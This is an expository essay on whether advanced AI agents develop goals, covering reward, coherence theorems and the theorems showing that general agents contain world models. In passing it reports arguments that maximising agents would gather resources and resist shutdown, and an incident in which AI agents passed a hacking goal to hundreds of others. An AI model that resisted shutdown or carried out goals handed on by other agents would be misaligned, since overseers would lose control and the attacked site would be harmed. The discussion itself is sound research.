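*Math for AI Safety* (Levine, 2026) cites *Reward is not the optimization target*, a 2022 essay by the AI safety researcher Alex Turner, for the point that an agent trained to maximise a reward often doesn't adopt that reward as its own aim, especially in conditions unlike its training. Reward strengthens whatever computation in the network led up to it. If a robot earns reward for putting rubbish in a bin, training may strengthen the computations for recognising rubbish, walking to bins and letting go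 at the right moment. Like the corridor agent, the robot needn't represent the reward.

The way engineers handle rewards supports Turner. *Reframing Superintelligence* (Drexler, 2019) describes DeepMind's work on agents that learn many Atari games at once. The games keep score on very different scales, so researchers had to keep adjusting the rewards to make them useful for training. The researchers treated the rewards as training signals. If the rewards had been the agent's utilities, each adjustment would have changed how much one game mattered to the agent compared with another.

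Turner's conclusion doesn't hold for every design. *When is reward ever the optimization target* recounts that the writer Gwern replied that reward is the target for a broad range of RL algorithms, while Turner thought the conditions for this were too narrow to apply to RL systems as they grow more powerful. AIXI and MuZero clearly fit Gwern's view, since both add up predicted rewards while choosing an action. A policy that acts without this calculation clearly fits Turner's. Language models are harder to place. They learn about reward from text before RL begins, so RL could strengthen reasoning about reward if that reasoning happens to lead to high scores.

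### Intelligence without a goal

In *AI safety without goal-directed behavior*, AI safety researcher Rohin Shah argues that a superintelligent agent needn't pursue any goal, because a programmer could write an algorithm that selects actions without searching over them and rating their consequences. He had noticed that writing on AI risk tended to assume, without saying so, that an AI would maximise some long-term utility function. His alternatives include a system that carries out requests in ordinary language and has enough common sense not to stop people from giving it new requests.

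Shah's argument shows what somebody could write, whereas Soares is concerned with what training will find when nobody writes the algorithm directly. Both could be right, because it may be possible to write a kind of algorithm that training tends not to find.

Drexler proposes thinking of advanced AI as a collection of services. A translation system has no goal beyond translating the sentence it is given, and making it more intelligent improves the translation without widening the goal. Developers also pay for computing time, so they have a reason to train away any planning that doesn't help with the task. He thinks that agents with broad, lasting goals are only some of the possible highly capable systems, but he calls the unintended emergence of problematic agent behaviour a real concern.

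Lance Fortnow, a computer scientist, objects to saying that computers want things. *Computers Don't Want* (2025), his post on the blog Computational Complexity responding to Yudkowsky and Soares's book, starts from the Turing machine, which follows simple instructions and has no desires. People can't always work out what a complicated program will do, but he warns against taking that as evidence of agency. If an AI seems to pursue goals, he writes, "it's a property of its training and not evidence of independent agency."

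Readers replied that brains, too, may only be doing computation, and that following instructions at a low level could amount to agency at a higher one. Levine similarly thinks that "software can't have goals" is right for calculators and compilers, but that describing AI agents by their goals increasingly helps to predict them. His example is an attack on the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026, in which hundreds of AI agents adopted the goal of hacking the site after another AI agent, not a person, gave it to them. That goal was still an instruction, so the case is clearer evidence that agents pass goals along than that training creates them.

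Fortnow concedes that goal-like behaviour comes from training. Yudkowsky and Soares agree, and this is why they are worried. For safety, whether the behaviour persists when somebody tries to stop it matters more than whether to call it "wanting".

### Two claims inside the counter-argument

The claim that "a ranking appears only if someone puts it there" can mean that a programmer must write the ranking into the agent (the hand-coding reading), or only that training must favour agents that have one (the selection reading).

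The hand-coding reading fits Deep Blue perfectly and AlphaZero fairly well. Chess makes the reading look better than it is, because the rules define winning exactly and a program can check whether a position is a win. A programmer scoring a robot that tidies houses has two main options, both poor. The score could depend on the camera image, but then the robot would score well by staring at a tidy corner and badly by turning to pick up a cup behind it. Or the score could depend on the robot's internal picture of the house, which could keep track of the cup while the camera points elsewhere. But the programmer would have to know in advance how an untrained network will represent cups, floors and untidiness, and that representation may change as the robot learns.

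MuZero shows this difficulty on a small scale. Schrittwieser and colleagues did not require its internal states to match the real state of the game, so they couldn't have written scores for those states by hand. The value function had to be learned together with the states. An agent that plans in the open world will need a learned evaluation for the same reason. This is a strong argument against the hand-coding reading, though it doesn't prove that every capable agent must evaluate states, since a policy acting alone might not need to.

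A learned evaluation will contain mistakes, and a planner that searches for high scores will tend to find the plans it overrates. If the evaluation badly overrates one plan in a thousand, a search through a million plans will find about a thousand of these and put them near the top of the list. The agent would still behave consistently, because it would always choose the plan with the highest score, so strange scores would not necessarily make it act at random or achieve little. Such an agent would have a ranking that nobody wrote or intended. People could correct the ranking with more examples, at least while the agent let them, and further learning could also make it drift.

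The selection reading could still be right, but it no longer clearly contradicts Soares, who already argues that training strengthens whatever succeeds. If agents succeed at long tasks full of surprises by ranking outcomes, training on those tasks selects for ranking, and both sides predict the same agent. To disagree with Soares, a defender of the selection reading has to name the hard tasks that an agent can master without coming to rank outcomes.

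Chess is one possible example of skill without a stored ranking of states, since BT4's policy network plays so well on its own. But the aim is the same in every game, and a network can learn moves that serve a fixed aim without storing that aim anywhere. A grandmaster-level chess network is therefore weak evidence about an agent that has to handle unfamiliar problems over several months.

Drexler's more general answer is to limit the scope and duration of tasks. Shah sketches how this could work for a long project. One service gets an hour to produce a plan, another spends an hour on the next step and leaves instructions for the service that follows, and each is trained only on its own hour. This could remove the incentive to pursue outcomes months away. But the plan and instructions must then carry the project's aim from one hour to the next, so the system as a whole steers towards an outcome,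 as a language model in a scaffold can, even if each service aims only to finish its own task. This arrangement would improve safety if people can read and change the instructions.

The answer also depends on how separate the services are. *Updating Drexler's CAIS model* criticises Drexler's report for neglecting foundation models, large networks that developers train once on broad data and then use for many purposes. The report gave the impression that each task would have a new model trained from scratch. Drexler later extended his account to language models in an essay with nearly the same title, *Reframing Superintelligence*, which treats general intelligence as a property of flexible systems of services. But if a single network provides most of those services, a tendency that helps in all of them could develop even if each task ends within an hour.

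### Pressure from customers

Although Shah considers goalless intelligence possible, he thinks a superintelligent system would quite likely be goal-directed by default, because goal-directed systems are economically efficient. He wants researchers to look for alternatives that keep this efficiency.

A less hopeful commenter on Shah's essay argued that goal-directed agents are efficient without extra work, while the alternatives must be made both efficient and safe, and competition may push them towards imitating goal-directed agents anyway. Shah answered that a real chance of catastrophe is itself an economic cost, so developers who understood it would have a reason to choose something else. He admitted they might underestimate the danger or feel compelled to race, and said the point had changed his view significantly.

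A small change can turn a system without goals into a goal-directed one. Another commenter gave logical reasoning programs as the classic example of AI without goals, since they only try to prove or disprove statements. Shah agreed, but pointed out that if someone acted in the world by asking such a program which action would maximise some function, the resulting behaviour would be goal-directed. The person asking would still have chosen the function.

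## A trader who cannot be exploited: what coherence theorems prove

An older argument for expecting AIs to rank outcomes comes from decision theory, and it doesn't depend on what programmers write or how long the tasks are. If an agent's preferences are inconsistent, a trader can repeatedly take its money. A sufficiently advanced agent wouldn't let that happen, so its preferences must be consistent. AI safety researchers have discussed versions of this argument since at least 2007, and many have claimed that mathematical theorems support it.

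### Three dollars a lap

Suppose an agent prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, and will pay 1 dollar for any swap it likes. It starts with A, and a trader offers it C for A and a dollar. It accepts, then pays a dollar to swap C for B, and another to swap B for A. The agent now has A, as it did at the start, and has lost 3 dollars. Each further round of trades costs it another 3. Philosophers call this a money pump.

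The loss can be time rather than money. In *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* (2017), Yudkowsky repeats an example from the computer scientist Steve Omohundro. Someone who prefers Berkeley to San Francisco, San Jose to Berkeley, and San Francisco to San Jose will waste a lot of time on taxi rides.

Cycles like this can arise naturally. In *Money-Pump Arguments* (2022), the philosopher Johan Gustafsson imagines a coffee drinker who can't taste the difference between one lump of sugar and two, or between two and three. When two cups taste the same, the drinker prefers the one with less sugar, and so prefers one lump to two and two to three. But the drinker can taste the difference between one lump and three, and prefers three.

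An agent that knows the trader's whole plan can escape the simple pump by reasoning backwards. It would accept the last swap, from B to A, so taking B would leave it with A and less money. It prefers C to that, so it pays once for C and then refuses to swap C for B.

In Gustafsson's answer, the trader asks for the payment first. The agent holds A, and the trader offers to end the session at once for a dollar. If the agent refuses, the trader offers B for A. If it refuses again, the trader offers C for A, and if it refuses that too, it keeps A for free. The agent would accept the last offer, since it prefers C to A. It would therefore accept the offer of B, since it prefers B to C. Refusing to pay at the start thus leads to B, and the agent prefers A to B even after losing a dollar. Because it foresees these later choices, it pays a dollar to keep A, which it could have kept for free by refusing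 every offer.

### Four axioms and a set of numbers

Avoiding cycles gives an agent an order of preference, but proponents of the argument usually also want numbers that cover gambles. These come from a theorem that John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern published in the 1940s. The theorem assumes four axioms about preferences between gambles, and it treats a guaranteed outcome as a gamble with one possible result.

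- Completeness: given any two gambles, the agent prefers one of them or is indifferent between them.
- Transitivity: if A is at least as good as B, and B is at least as good as C, then A is at least as good as C.
- Independence: if the agent prefers A to B, it also prefers a coin flip between A and C to a coin flip between B and C, and likewise for any other odds.
- Continuity: if the agent prefers A to B and B to C, it will give up B for a gamble between A and C when A is likely enough, and will keep B when C is likely enough.

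Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that preferences satisfy all four axioms if and only if there is a number for each outcome, its utility, such that the agent always prefers the gamble with the higher expected utility. A gamble's expected utility is the average of its outcomes' utilities, weighted by their probabilities.

For example, we can give A a utility of 1 and C a utility of 0. If the agent is indifferent between getting B for certain and a gamble with a 70% chance of A and a 30% chance of C, then B's utility is 0.7. We can use that number to predict other choices. An even chance of B or C is worth 0.35, while a 40% chance of A and a 60% chance of C is worth 0.40, so the agent should choose the second gamble. Doubling all the utilities wouldn't change any of its choices.

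Omohundro and Yudkowsky connected the theorem to AI. They argue that an agent whose choices don't fit any set of utilities will sometimes give up things it values and get nothing in return. They expect advanced agents to avoid such losses and so behave as if they maximised expected utility. Yudkowsky accepts that perfect consistency usually requires too much computation, but he thinks humans wouldn't notice the mistakes that a far more intelligent machine still made. Many writers on AI risk conclude from this that such agents will gather resources and resist being shut down.

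Yudkowsky describes a hospital administrator called Robert, who has 100 million dollars and cares only about how many lives he saves. Suppose Robert pays a million dollars for a liver transplant that saves one child, but refuses 10,000 dollars for hygiene training that should save a hundred patients. He could save more people by moving the money. If no such improvement is possible, Robert acts as if he had set a consistent price on a life, perhaps 500,000 dollars, even if he has never thought of one. But Yudkowsky has to assume that Robert wants to save lives. The mathematics relies on that assumption to derive the price, so it can't show that Robert wants anything.

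### A utility function for a twitching robot

In *Coherence arguments do not entail goal-directed behavior* (2018), Shah objected that every possible agent passes this test. Take any policy at all and define

U(h, a) = 1 if the policy takes action a after history h, and 0 otherwise.

Over ten steps, the policy scores 10 out of 10. Any policy that behaves differently scores less, so the original policy maximises U. (If runs can end early, the definition needs a small repair, or a policy might gain by departing once in order to last longer. Giving no further points after the first departure fixes this.)

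Shah's examples include a robot that constantly twitches, an agent that always picks the action whose name begins with "A", and an agent that follows a randomly generated policy. None of them seems to have a goal, yet each maximises a utility function and nobody can exploit it. Such an agent might even be intelligent, in the sense that it predicts the future very well but never uses those predictions to choose its actions.

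The victim of the money pump also passes this test. It may have wanted C at noon, B at one o'clock and A at two, and paid 3 dollars to get them in that order. Gustafsson rules out this kind of explanation by counting two outcomes as different only if a rational agent may care about the difference. That rule makes sense in a theory of rationality, but nothing guarantees that an AI will follow it.

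Shah's U also has the same weakness as the story about Dennett's lectern. Someone has to know the policy before writing U down, so U can't be used to predict anything new, and it fails the second of the five tests. Shah argues that the theorem alone can't provide anything better. He accepts that AIs may have goals, but thinks the case for expecting them needs facts about how people build or train AIs. He also expects that an agent that explicitly contains and maximises a utility function would usually pursue goals, because the function would have to be fairly simple.

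### An agent that circles three rooms

Shah's construction works because U can depend on the agent's whole history and its next action. It can't be used if utility may depend only on the current state.

An agent moves among three connected rooms. At each step it can stay where it is or go to either of the other two. If it circles forever from room 1 to room 2 to room 3 and back to room 1, no strict ranking of the rooms can explain its behavior, because one room would have to be the best, and the agent keeps leaving it when it could stay. If the rooms are worth 1, 2 and 3 points per step, for example, circling earns 6 points every three steps, while staying in the best room earns 9.

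The restriction rules out 24 of the 27 policies in which the agent's next room depends only on its current one (three options in each of three rooms). All 27 maximise some utility function over histories and actions, but only 3 maximise one that strictly ranks the rooms. Those 3 policies go straight to room 1 and stay there, or do the same with room 2 or room 3.

The result depends on the agent being free to stay in a room. If each door locked behind the agent and only the next one opened, circling might be the quickest way back to its favourite room. The ranking also has to be strict, because an agent that is indifferent between the rooms can move among them in any order.

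Most importantly, the result depends on what counts as the state. Suppose the agent is a cleaning robot and dust settles in whichever rooms it isn't cleaning. Circling may then keep total dust as low as possible. This robot ranks world states by how dusty they are, but someone who recorded only its position would wrongly conclude that it ranks nothing. If the state includes a clock, circling also fits a preference for room 1 at noon and room 2 at one o'clock. If the state includes a full record of the past, Shah's construction works again and all 27 policies fit some ranking.

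Shah agrees that the theorem is more interesting when it concerns world states. But he sees no reason to assume that an AI's utility would depend only on those states, and he notes that snapshots of the world can't capture everything people care about.

### Which description is shorter

Ronny Fernandez accepted Shah's logic but thought it missed an important connection. In *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior* (2019), he compares two programs that predict the twitching robot. One prints "twitch" over and over. The other models the entire world, works out the consequences of every possible twitch and picks the one that maximises Shah's U. The second program is much longer and predicts no better.

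A chess program's next move, by contrast, is much easier to predict by asking which move would help it win than by working through its code on paper. Fernandez proposes that a system's behaviour is goal-directed if the shortest program that predicts it does so by treating the system as a maximiser of expected utility. In his observer-relative version, a system seems goal-directed to you if treating it as a maximiser is the best way you have to predict it. The proposal resembles the calculation by Orseau and colleagues, which compares agent explanations with device explanations.

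Shah replied that this proves too much if people use it to argue that AI is dangerous. Many of his relatives understand their laptops best by treating them as pursuing some goal, but they needn't worry that the laptops will take over the world. His example counts against the version relative to the observer, but not against the version about the shortest program. Another commenter objected that testing whether the maximiser description fits requires working out what the system would do in many situations, and by then one could simply check whether it would deceive anyone.

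Fernandez's proposal is a good way to recognise a ranking, but it doesn't give a reason to expect one. He believed the description would fit most systems more intelligent than humans, and left the argument for another essay.

### A pressure instead of a proof

Katja Grace, an AI researcher, gave a reason of that kind in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* (2021). She agreed that consistency doesn't rule out any behaviour, but argued that it can still make some kinds of behaviour more likely. On her view, what matters is whether an agent's behaviour is consistent with its actual internal preferences, not whether an outsider could invent preferences that fit the behaviour.

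She compares two parked cars, each with a couple inside. One couple is happy to sit there. In the other car, one partner wants to climb a mountain and the other wants to swim in the sea, and neither will give way. The cars behave identically for now, but the second couple will probably settle the argument and drive off.

In her AI example, an assistant offers to buy its user a gym membership for 5 dollars a week. It upgrades to a 7-dollar membership with morning classes, then saves a dollar by agreeing that the user will only use the gym in the evenings. It now pays 6 dollars, a dollar more than it first offered, for a membership whose classes the user can't attend. One could invent a utility function that ranks this sequence highest. But if the assistant wants its user to have a good membership and more money, it has a reason to change, and the people who built it have a reason to change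 it.

Grace describes three ways such pressure could act: an agent might revise its own preferences, designers or selection might favour more consistent agents, and consistent agents might outcompete the rest. She expects an agent under this pressure to end up with preferences close to those it started with. If it values a red ball at anywhere from 10 to 15 blue balls, it will more likely settle on 12 than develop a strong desire for one particular sequence of balls. It would then waste less effort working against itself, and so pursue its aims more forcefully.

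She doesn't know how strong the pressure is, and notes that humans are still inconsistent after hundreds of thousands of years. AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* (2021), a summary written mainly by Grace, lists rough conditions for an agent to reform itself. The agent must be able to detect the inconsistency, face a large enough risk of loss to make the problem a priority, see the loss as a reason to become consistent, and be able to change its own preferences.

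In a comment on Grace's essay, Shah replied that he had been attacking a different step. He accepted that the argument can take an agent that already cares about fairly simple things from having goals weakly to having them strongly. He had denied only that intelligence by itself shows that an agent cares about anything. Grace largely agreed, and suggested that the pressure toward consistency probably vanishes for agents with no goals at all. On this view, consistency may sharpen a ranking that an agent already has, but something else must create that ranking.

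Richard Ngo, another AI researcher, objected on more basic grounds that he didn't think anyone knew what it means for a real agent to have the internal preferences Grace relied on. He pointed out that her own definition was still based on behaviour. He compared utility to health points in a computer game, where a character dies when the points reach zero. People can prove theorems about health points, which are clearly related to real health, but it would be a mistake to design an artificial liver to maximise them.

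A commenter replied that theorems about health points would greatly help doctors decide whom to treat first. Ngo agreed, but said he was worried about people using such a concept to understand how a liver works. The fourth test is meant to address this worry by experiment. If changing a particular pattern of activity reliably changes which outcome an agent pursues, then the term "internal preferences" refers to something definite, at least in that agent.

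### Whether avoiding exploitation is worth the trouble

The philosopher Adam Bales doubts that advanced AIs will avoid exploitation completely. In *Will AI Avoid Exploitation?* (2023), he says that the full argument needs a money pump for each of the four axioms, and that nobody has one for continuity. An agent can violate that axiom by refusing to accept any risk of C, however small. Such an agent might pay a penny to remove a risk of C, whether that risk is 10% or 0.01%. It gets a lower risk of C for its penny, so it doesn't suffer a guaranteed loss, even if the trade may look foolish.

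He also points to successful organisations with cyclic preferences. Suppose Alice, Bob and Carol make up a company's board. From best to worst, Alice ranks three plans Z, X, Y, Bob ranks them X, Y, Z, and Carol ranks them Y, Z, X. By majority vote, the board prefers X to Y, Y to Z and Z to X. Many boards still decide by majority vote despite fierce competition between companies, presumably because the cycles do little harm or because voting has other advantages.

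To exploit an agent's inconsistent preferences, a trader has to know what they are and have the right goods to trade. It would often be easier to lie to the agent or to know more about the stock market, and consistent preferences don't protect against either. Making an AI's preferences consistent also takes effort that developers could spend on making it better at finance, and exact maximisation of expected utility quickly becomes too hard to compute.

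An AI designing its successor might have another reason to leave a preference cycle in place. If it prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, it can make the successor consistent only by removing one of those preferences. A successor that prefers A to C might then pay to swap C for A, which its designer would see as paying to make things worse.

Bales concludes that exploitation pushes AIs towards behaving roughly like maximisers, especially in situations they often meet. He argues that this tells us something useful only if we also limit which utility functions an AI could plausibly have. Most of the predictive power would come from that limit, which has to be based on knowledge about AI systems because the axioms don't provide it.

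### A Fabergé egg and a wedding album

The philosopher Elliott Thornley went further and denied that coherence theorems exist. In *There are no coherence theorems* (2023), he examines the results that people usually cite and finds that none shows that an agent must maximise expected utility or else pursue a strategy that is worse by its own standards. The von Neumann-Morgenstern theorem doesn't mention losses or exploitation. Dutch book arguments involve guaranteed losses, but they constrain an agent's beliefs, not its preferences. The complete class theorem concerns strategies that do worse in some circumstances and better in none, but it assumes that the agent's preferences are already complete and transitive.

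Thornley concentrates on completeness. A person offered either a Fabergé egg or their long-lost wedding album might prefer neither. If they were indifferent, adding a dollar to the egg would make them prefer it. Many people would still have no preference, so they have what Thornley calls a preferential gap between the two. An agent with even one such gap violates completeness, so no utility function represents its preferences.

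A trader could exploit the gap if the agent ignored its past choices. The agent could start with the egg and a dollar, swap both for the album, then swap the album for the egg, losing a dollar without objecting to either swap. Thornley proposes that the agent never choose something worse than an option it has already turned down. After giving up the egg and the dollar, it would then refuse the egg alone and keep the album. This doesn't go against its preferences, since it never preferred the egg to the album. Thornley shows that this policy protects the agent from every money pump that targets gaps. If the agent has transitive strict preferences, knows which trades are coming and can reason backwards, the policy also never requires it to act against its preferences.

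The policy makes the agent's choices depend on its past as well as its current options. An agent that started with the album might trade it for the egg, but one that gave up the egg and a dollar to get the album would refuse the same trade.

Shah replied with a small theorem that if an agent names a price for every possible swap and nobody can money-pump it, then its preferences contain no cycles. Thornley accepted the proof but said it did not show that the agent maximizes expected utility. Shah acknowledged that the theorem assumes completeness, because the agent has a price for every pair. By the end they agreed about the mathematics and disagreed mainly about whether earlier writers had made a serious mistake. Bales suspects that the money-pump argument for completeness succeeds if the purpose is only to predict an AI's behaviour.

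Two papers from 2026 report a gap in the opposite direction. Both concern a theorem by the statistician Leonard Savage, which derives probabilities and utilities from preferences. *Savage's Axioms Make Dominated Acts Expected Utility Maxima* and *Savage Without Monotonicity* show that an agent can obey Savage's axioms and still rate an option no higher than another that is worse in every relevant case.

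An idealised lottery shows how this can happen. It draws a positive whole number, and each number has probability zero even though one is certain to come up. A bonus worth 1/n units of utility if the number n comes up is an improvement whatever happens. But the expected gain is zero, because any finite set of numbers has probability zero, and setting aside enough of the lowest numbers leaves only bonuses as small as one likes. The example needs infinitely many possibilities and hardly threatens a practical agent, but it further weakens the supposed equivalence between maximising expected utility and avoiding pointless losses.

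Thornley's result matters more for whether agents rank states. It implies that an agent need not have a single utility function, but his agent still ranks many states. It prefers the egg with a dollar to the egg alone, and would work around obstacles to keep the dollar. An agent can steer towards some outcomes and away from others without ranking every pair.

### What training would have to add

To conclude from these theorems that an agent ranks states of the world, we need several further assumptions. The agent must have preferences that guide its choices. Those preferences must be about states, with some limit on how much history a state can contain. They must also cover enough pairs of states to direct behaviour and stay the same from one situation to the next.

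Reinforcement learning partly supplies the restriction to states. Defenders of the older argument reply to Shah that training which scores later results will penalise an agent for running in circles. In the three rooms, suppose the agent earns 1 point for each step it spends in room 3. Staying there earns 1 point per step, while circling earns a third of a point, so training favours staying. In the five-cell corridor from the first section, a needless step left and back multiplies the value of the eventual reward by 0.9 × 0.9, or 0.81. Such detours reduce the agent's reward even if no trader exploits it. This is a sound answer to the twitching robot wherever the reward depends on results.

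But training can also score conduct. *Decision theory doesn't prove that useful strong AIs will doom us all* (2026) describes a financial agent that does what a profit-maximising agent would do when that is legal, and otherwise makes no trade. Its choices maximise a utility function, but that function depends on its actions. A developer might produce it by training the profit-maximiser and then a second agent to imitate its legal trades, which would very roughly double the cost. The essay also mentions MONA, a method that trains an agent on the reward for its current step and an overseer's approval of its action, but not on the rewards of later steps.

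The same essay concedes that results are often easier to score than conduct, since a firm learns its profits every day but may wait years for a court to rule on its conduct. Developers therefore have a practical reason, unrelated to money pumps, to train on outcomes.

It is also unclear what a state is for a neural network. RL theory assumes that a state contains everything needed to predict what comes next. Harutyunyan, Dabney and Precup (2026) point out in *Cohering Reinforcement Learning* that deep RL agents construct their own states and may never arrive at ones that meet this assumption. An agent's internal state could therefore mix facts about the present with traces of how the agent got there. Rewarding results doesn't fully determine which of these the agent will respond to in a new situation.

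Whether an RL agent has complete preferences depends on its design. An agent that chooses by comparing the outputs of a learned value function, as MuZero's search does, can compare any two states it evaluates, because one number is always greater than or equal to the other. Because numbers are ordered, its preferences also can't form a cycle while the value function stays fixed. Neither property is guaranteed for a policy that chooses actions without comparing values.

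RL does least to ensure that preferences stay the same across situations. Suppose a developer trains one agent on three separate tasks, rewarding it for choosing A over B in the first, B over C in the second, and C over A in the third. These choices form a cycle, but the agent can earn full marks forever because no single run combines the three tasks. It has learned what each task rewards and has had no reason to make its choices fit one ranking. To remove the cycle, the developer would have to let the agent trade repeatedly within a single run and subtract a point each time its trades complete the cycle. Later work has measured how often language models' choices form such cycles.

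## An agent that takes its goal as an input: what capability provably forces

Coherence theorems show what form an agent's preferences must take. Some newer theorems start from the agent's capabilities instead, and show that if it succeeds at a wide enough range of tasks, its behaviour must contain accurate information about what its actions lead to. This is close to a mathematical version of the claim that hard tasks force structure on an agent, so it matters whether that structure includes a ranking of states.

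The agents in these theorems are goal-conditioned, meaning that they receive a goal as an input and can receive a different one next time. The driver with the map, who goes wherever the passenger asks, works this way, and a language model with a prompt roughly does too.

### Goal depth and failure rate

In *General agents contain world models*, Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) consider an agent in an environment with a finite number of states and at least two actions. Taking a given action in a given state leads to each possible next state with a fixed probability, and every state can be reached from every other. The agent sees the whole state and doesn't choose its actions at random. They define a world model as an estimate of these transition probabilities.

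A simple goal requires something to happen now, at the next step or eventually. Simple goals can form a sequence, to be achieved in order, or a set of alternatives, any one of which is enough. Richens and colleagues give the example of a maintenance robot that can either carry out a repair step by step or find an engineer and raise the alarm. The depth of a goal, n, is the number of sub-goals in its longest sequence.

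The failure rate, δ, is relative to the best possible agent. If δ is 0.1, the agent achieves every goal of depth n or less with at least 90% of the highest possible probability. If the best possible robot would get the machine fixed or the engineer alerted 80% of the time, this robot must do so at least 72% of the time. The definition requires only competence, so the result doesn't rely on the axioms behind the coherence theorems.

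### Reading a probability from a series of choices

The proof works by offering the agent either-or goals. Suppose the five-cell corridor has a slippery patch, so that a step right from cell 3 reaches cell 4 with probability 0.7 and otherwise leaves the agent where it was. Runs no longer end at cell 5. The agent starts in cell 2, and its goal is to do either of these:

- step left first, then try the patch ten times and get across at most k times;
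- step right first, then try the patch ten times and get across more than k times.

The agent can't influence the patch, so what matters most is its first step, which commits it to one alternative. If k is 6, the chance of at most six crossings is 35% and the chance of more is 65%, so a good agent steps right. If k is 7, the chance of at most seven crossings is 62% and the chance of more is 38%, so it steps left. An agent with a failure rate of 0.1 must choose the better alternative in both cases, because the worse one has much less than 90% of the better one's chance.

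An observer who raises k from 0 and watches for the switch can therefore tell that the agent's attempts to cross the patch succeed about seven times in ten. The observer doesn't need to test the patch or look inside the agent.

Ten attempts make a goal of depth 21, with one sub-goal for the first step and two for each attempt. More attempts give a more precise estimate. If P is the true probability and P̂ is the estimate, Richens and colleagues prove that

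|P̂ − P| ≤ √( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) ).

For a transition that happens half the time, the largest possible error is:

| Goal depth n | Failure rate 0.1 | Failure rate 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.75 | above 1 |
| 51 | 0.11 | 0.32 |
| 501 | 0.03 | 0.10 |
| 5,001 | 0.01 | 0.03 |

At depth 2 the bound is useless, since any estimate between 0 and 1 is within 0.5 of 0.5. The bound becomes tight at greater depths, even for an agent that does only a tenth as well as the best possible one. Rare events are an exception. If P is 0.001, a failure rate of 0.1 at depth 501 still allows an error of about 0.002, twice the probability, so an agent could meet the conditions and know almost nothing about unusual accidents.

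### Immediate goals and single goals

Richens and colleagues also prove that an agent that pursues only immediate goals needs no world model. It needs to know which action is most likely to produce the desired state at the next step, but not how likely that is. They prove this using an environment in which every action has the same effects. Any choice is then optimal, so the agent's choices are consistent with any transition probability from 0 to 1.

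The theorem requires a range of goals as well as depth. An agent that only ever has to reach cell 5 will walk right whether the patch lets it across 1% of the time or 99% of the time, so we can't learn anything about the patch from its policy. Richens and colleagues require competence at only a small set of either-or goals for each transition, but one goal isn't enough. An agent trained on one lasting target is a natural place to look for a ranking of its own, but the theorem may not apply to it.

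### Twenty states and five actions

Richens and colleagues tested the method in a randomly generated environment with 20 states and 5 actions, where each action in each state had at most five possible results. They trained agents on between 500 and 10,000 steps of random wandering, ten agents for each amount, and then tried to recover the transition probabilities from the agents' choices.

With goals of depth 10, the average error was 0.17 for agents trained for 500 steps and 0.07 for agents trained for 10,000 steps. Increasing the depth to 600 reduced the error to 0.03 for the 10,000-step agents but only to 0.16 for the 500-step agents, presumably because the latter had a poor model of the environment. Every agent failed completely at some goals, which violates the theorem's conditions, but the method still worked because the agents did well on average.

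These agents were model-based, meaning they learned transition probabilities by exploring and used them to plan. The recovery method used only the agents' choices, so the experiment supports the claim that an observer can extract a model from behaviour. It can't show that an agent trained without a built-in model acquires one, and the support for that claim comes from the proof.

The proof shows that the policy contains the information, but Richens and colleagues note that it doesn't show how the agent uses it, for example whether it plans. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) makes this caveat more concrete. The agent only needs to reason about its first step, which is a bet. After that, it can achieve the best possible chance of success on the proof's goals by moving at random, because it has no deadline and will eventually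 reach the patch often enough. A time penalty might make the result false.

Cifuentes also extends the theorem to agents that choose at random, as long as the failure rate is below one half. An agent that always flipped a coin to choose between two opposite bets would achieve at least half of the best possible success rate, but its choices would reveal nothing.

### A bet at three to one

*What Capable Agents Must Know* (Nayebi, 2026) assumes that the agent is competent on average rather than at every goal. Nayebi measures competence by regret, the share of the best possible success rate that the agent fails to reach, averaged over a set of tests. The results cover agents that randomize their choices and, with suitable tests, agents that see only part of the state.

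They rest on a short calculation about bets. Suppose one side of a bet wins 75% of the time and the other wins 25%. The margin, the distance from an even chance, is 0.25. If an agent picks the worse side with probability w, it wins with probability 0.75 − 0.5w. Its regret is the drop in its win rate divided by the best possible win rate, 0.5w / 0.75, or two thirds of w. An agent with a regret of 0.1 therefore picks the worse side 15% of the time, and with the same regret on bets with a wider margin, it must pick the worse side less often.

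A bet reveals less when its odds are closer to even. If the odds are 55% to 45%, an agent with a regret of 0.1 can pick the worse side 55% of the time. Nayebi's theorems therefore require tests with enough clear-cut bets.

The same arithmetic shows why some tasks require memory. Suppose two corridors look identical from inside, but the agent passes a red lamp on the way into one and a blue lamp on the way into the other. A bet that wins 75% of the time in the red corridor wins 25% of the time in the blue one. An agent that has forgotten the lamp must bet the same way in both, so its error rates in the two corridors add up to 100%, and its average regret is at least a third. An agent with lower regret must remember something about the lamp.

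Nayebi derives different structures from different families of tasks:

| What the tasks test | What an agent with low enough regret must have |
|---|---|
| Each transition, through repeated bets, with the whole state visible | An approximate model of the transition probabilities |
| Future observations, with only part of the state visible | Predictions good enough to pick the likelier side of clear-cut bets |
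| The same observations, compared with lotteries at many different odds | Approximate probabilities for those observations |
| Pairs of situations that look the same but call for opposite bets | Memory of what distinguishes them |
| Several separate blocks of such bets | Memory that keeps the distinctions each block needs |
| Changing conditions that reverse the right bet | An internal record of which condition applies |
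| The same bets, given to two agents that store no unnecessary distinctions | Internal states that match, apart from their labels |

Working with averages gives a weaker guarantee, and an agent that is good only on average can be badly wrong about part of its world. In Richens and colleagues' theorem, the possible error shrinks towards zero as the goals get deeper, even if the failure rate is high. In Nayebi's version for fully visible states, with the same margin of 0.25 and regret of 0.1, the bound on the average error never falls below 0.15, however many attempts each test includes.

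The record of changing conditions comes closest to a preference. Nayebi compares it to the way emotions influence behaviour across many tasks, though he doesn't claim that such agents feel anything. A robot that should bet differently when its battery is low has to keep track of the battery. But the tests determine which bet is right in each condition, so the robot can bet correctly without preferring a charged battery to a low one.

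### A goal from outside

Both theorems describe a policy that takes its goal as an input from someone else. They show that the agent must have knowledge of consequences, but they don't show that it must have a ranking of its own.

Three agents that can achieve every goal in the slippery corridor as well as possible might still behave differently when nobody gives them a goal. One might walk to cell 5 and stay there, another might not move, and the third might wander at random. The observer would recover the same transition probabilities from all three, because the theorem makes no assumption about what they do without a goal.

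The theorem doesn't rule out a ranking either. If the first agent receives the goal of eventually reaching cell 1, it can visit cell 5 on the way and still succeed every time, since the goal has no deadline. The fifth test checks for this kind of behaviour, a preference that appears wherever an assigned goal leaves the agent a choice. An agent can score perfectly on every assigned goal and still pass that test.

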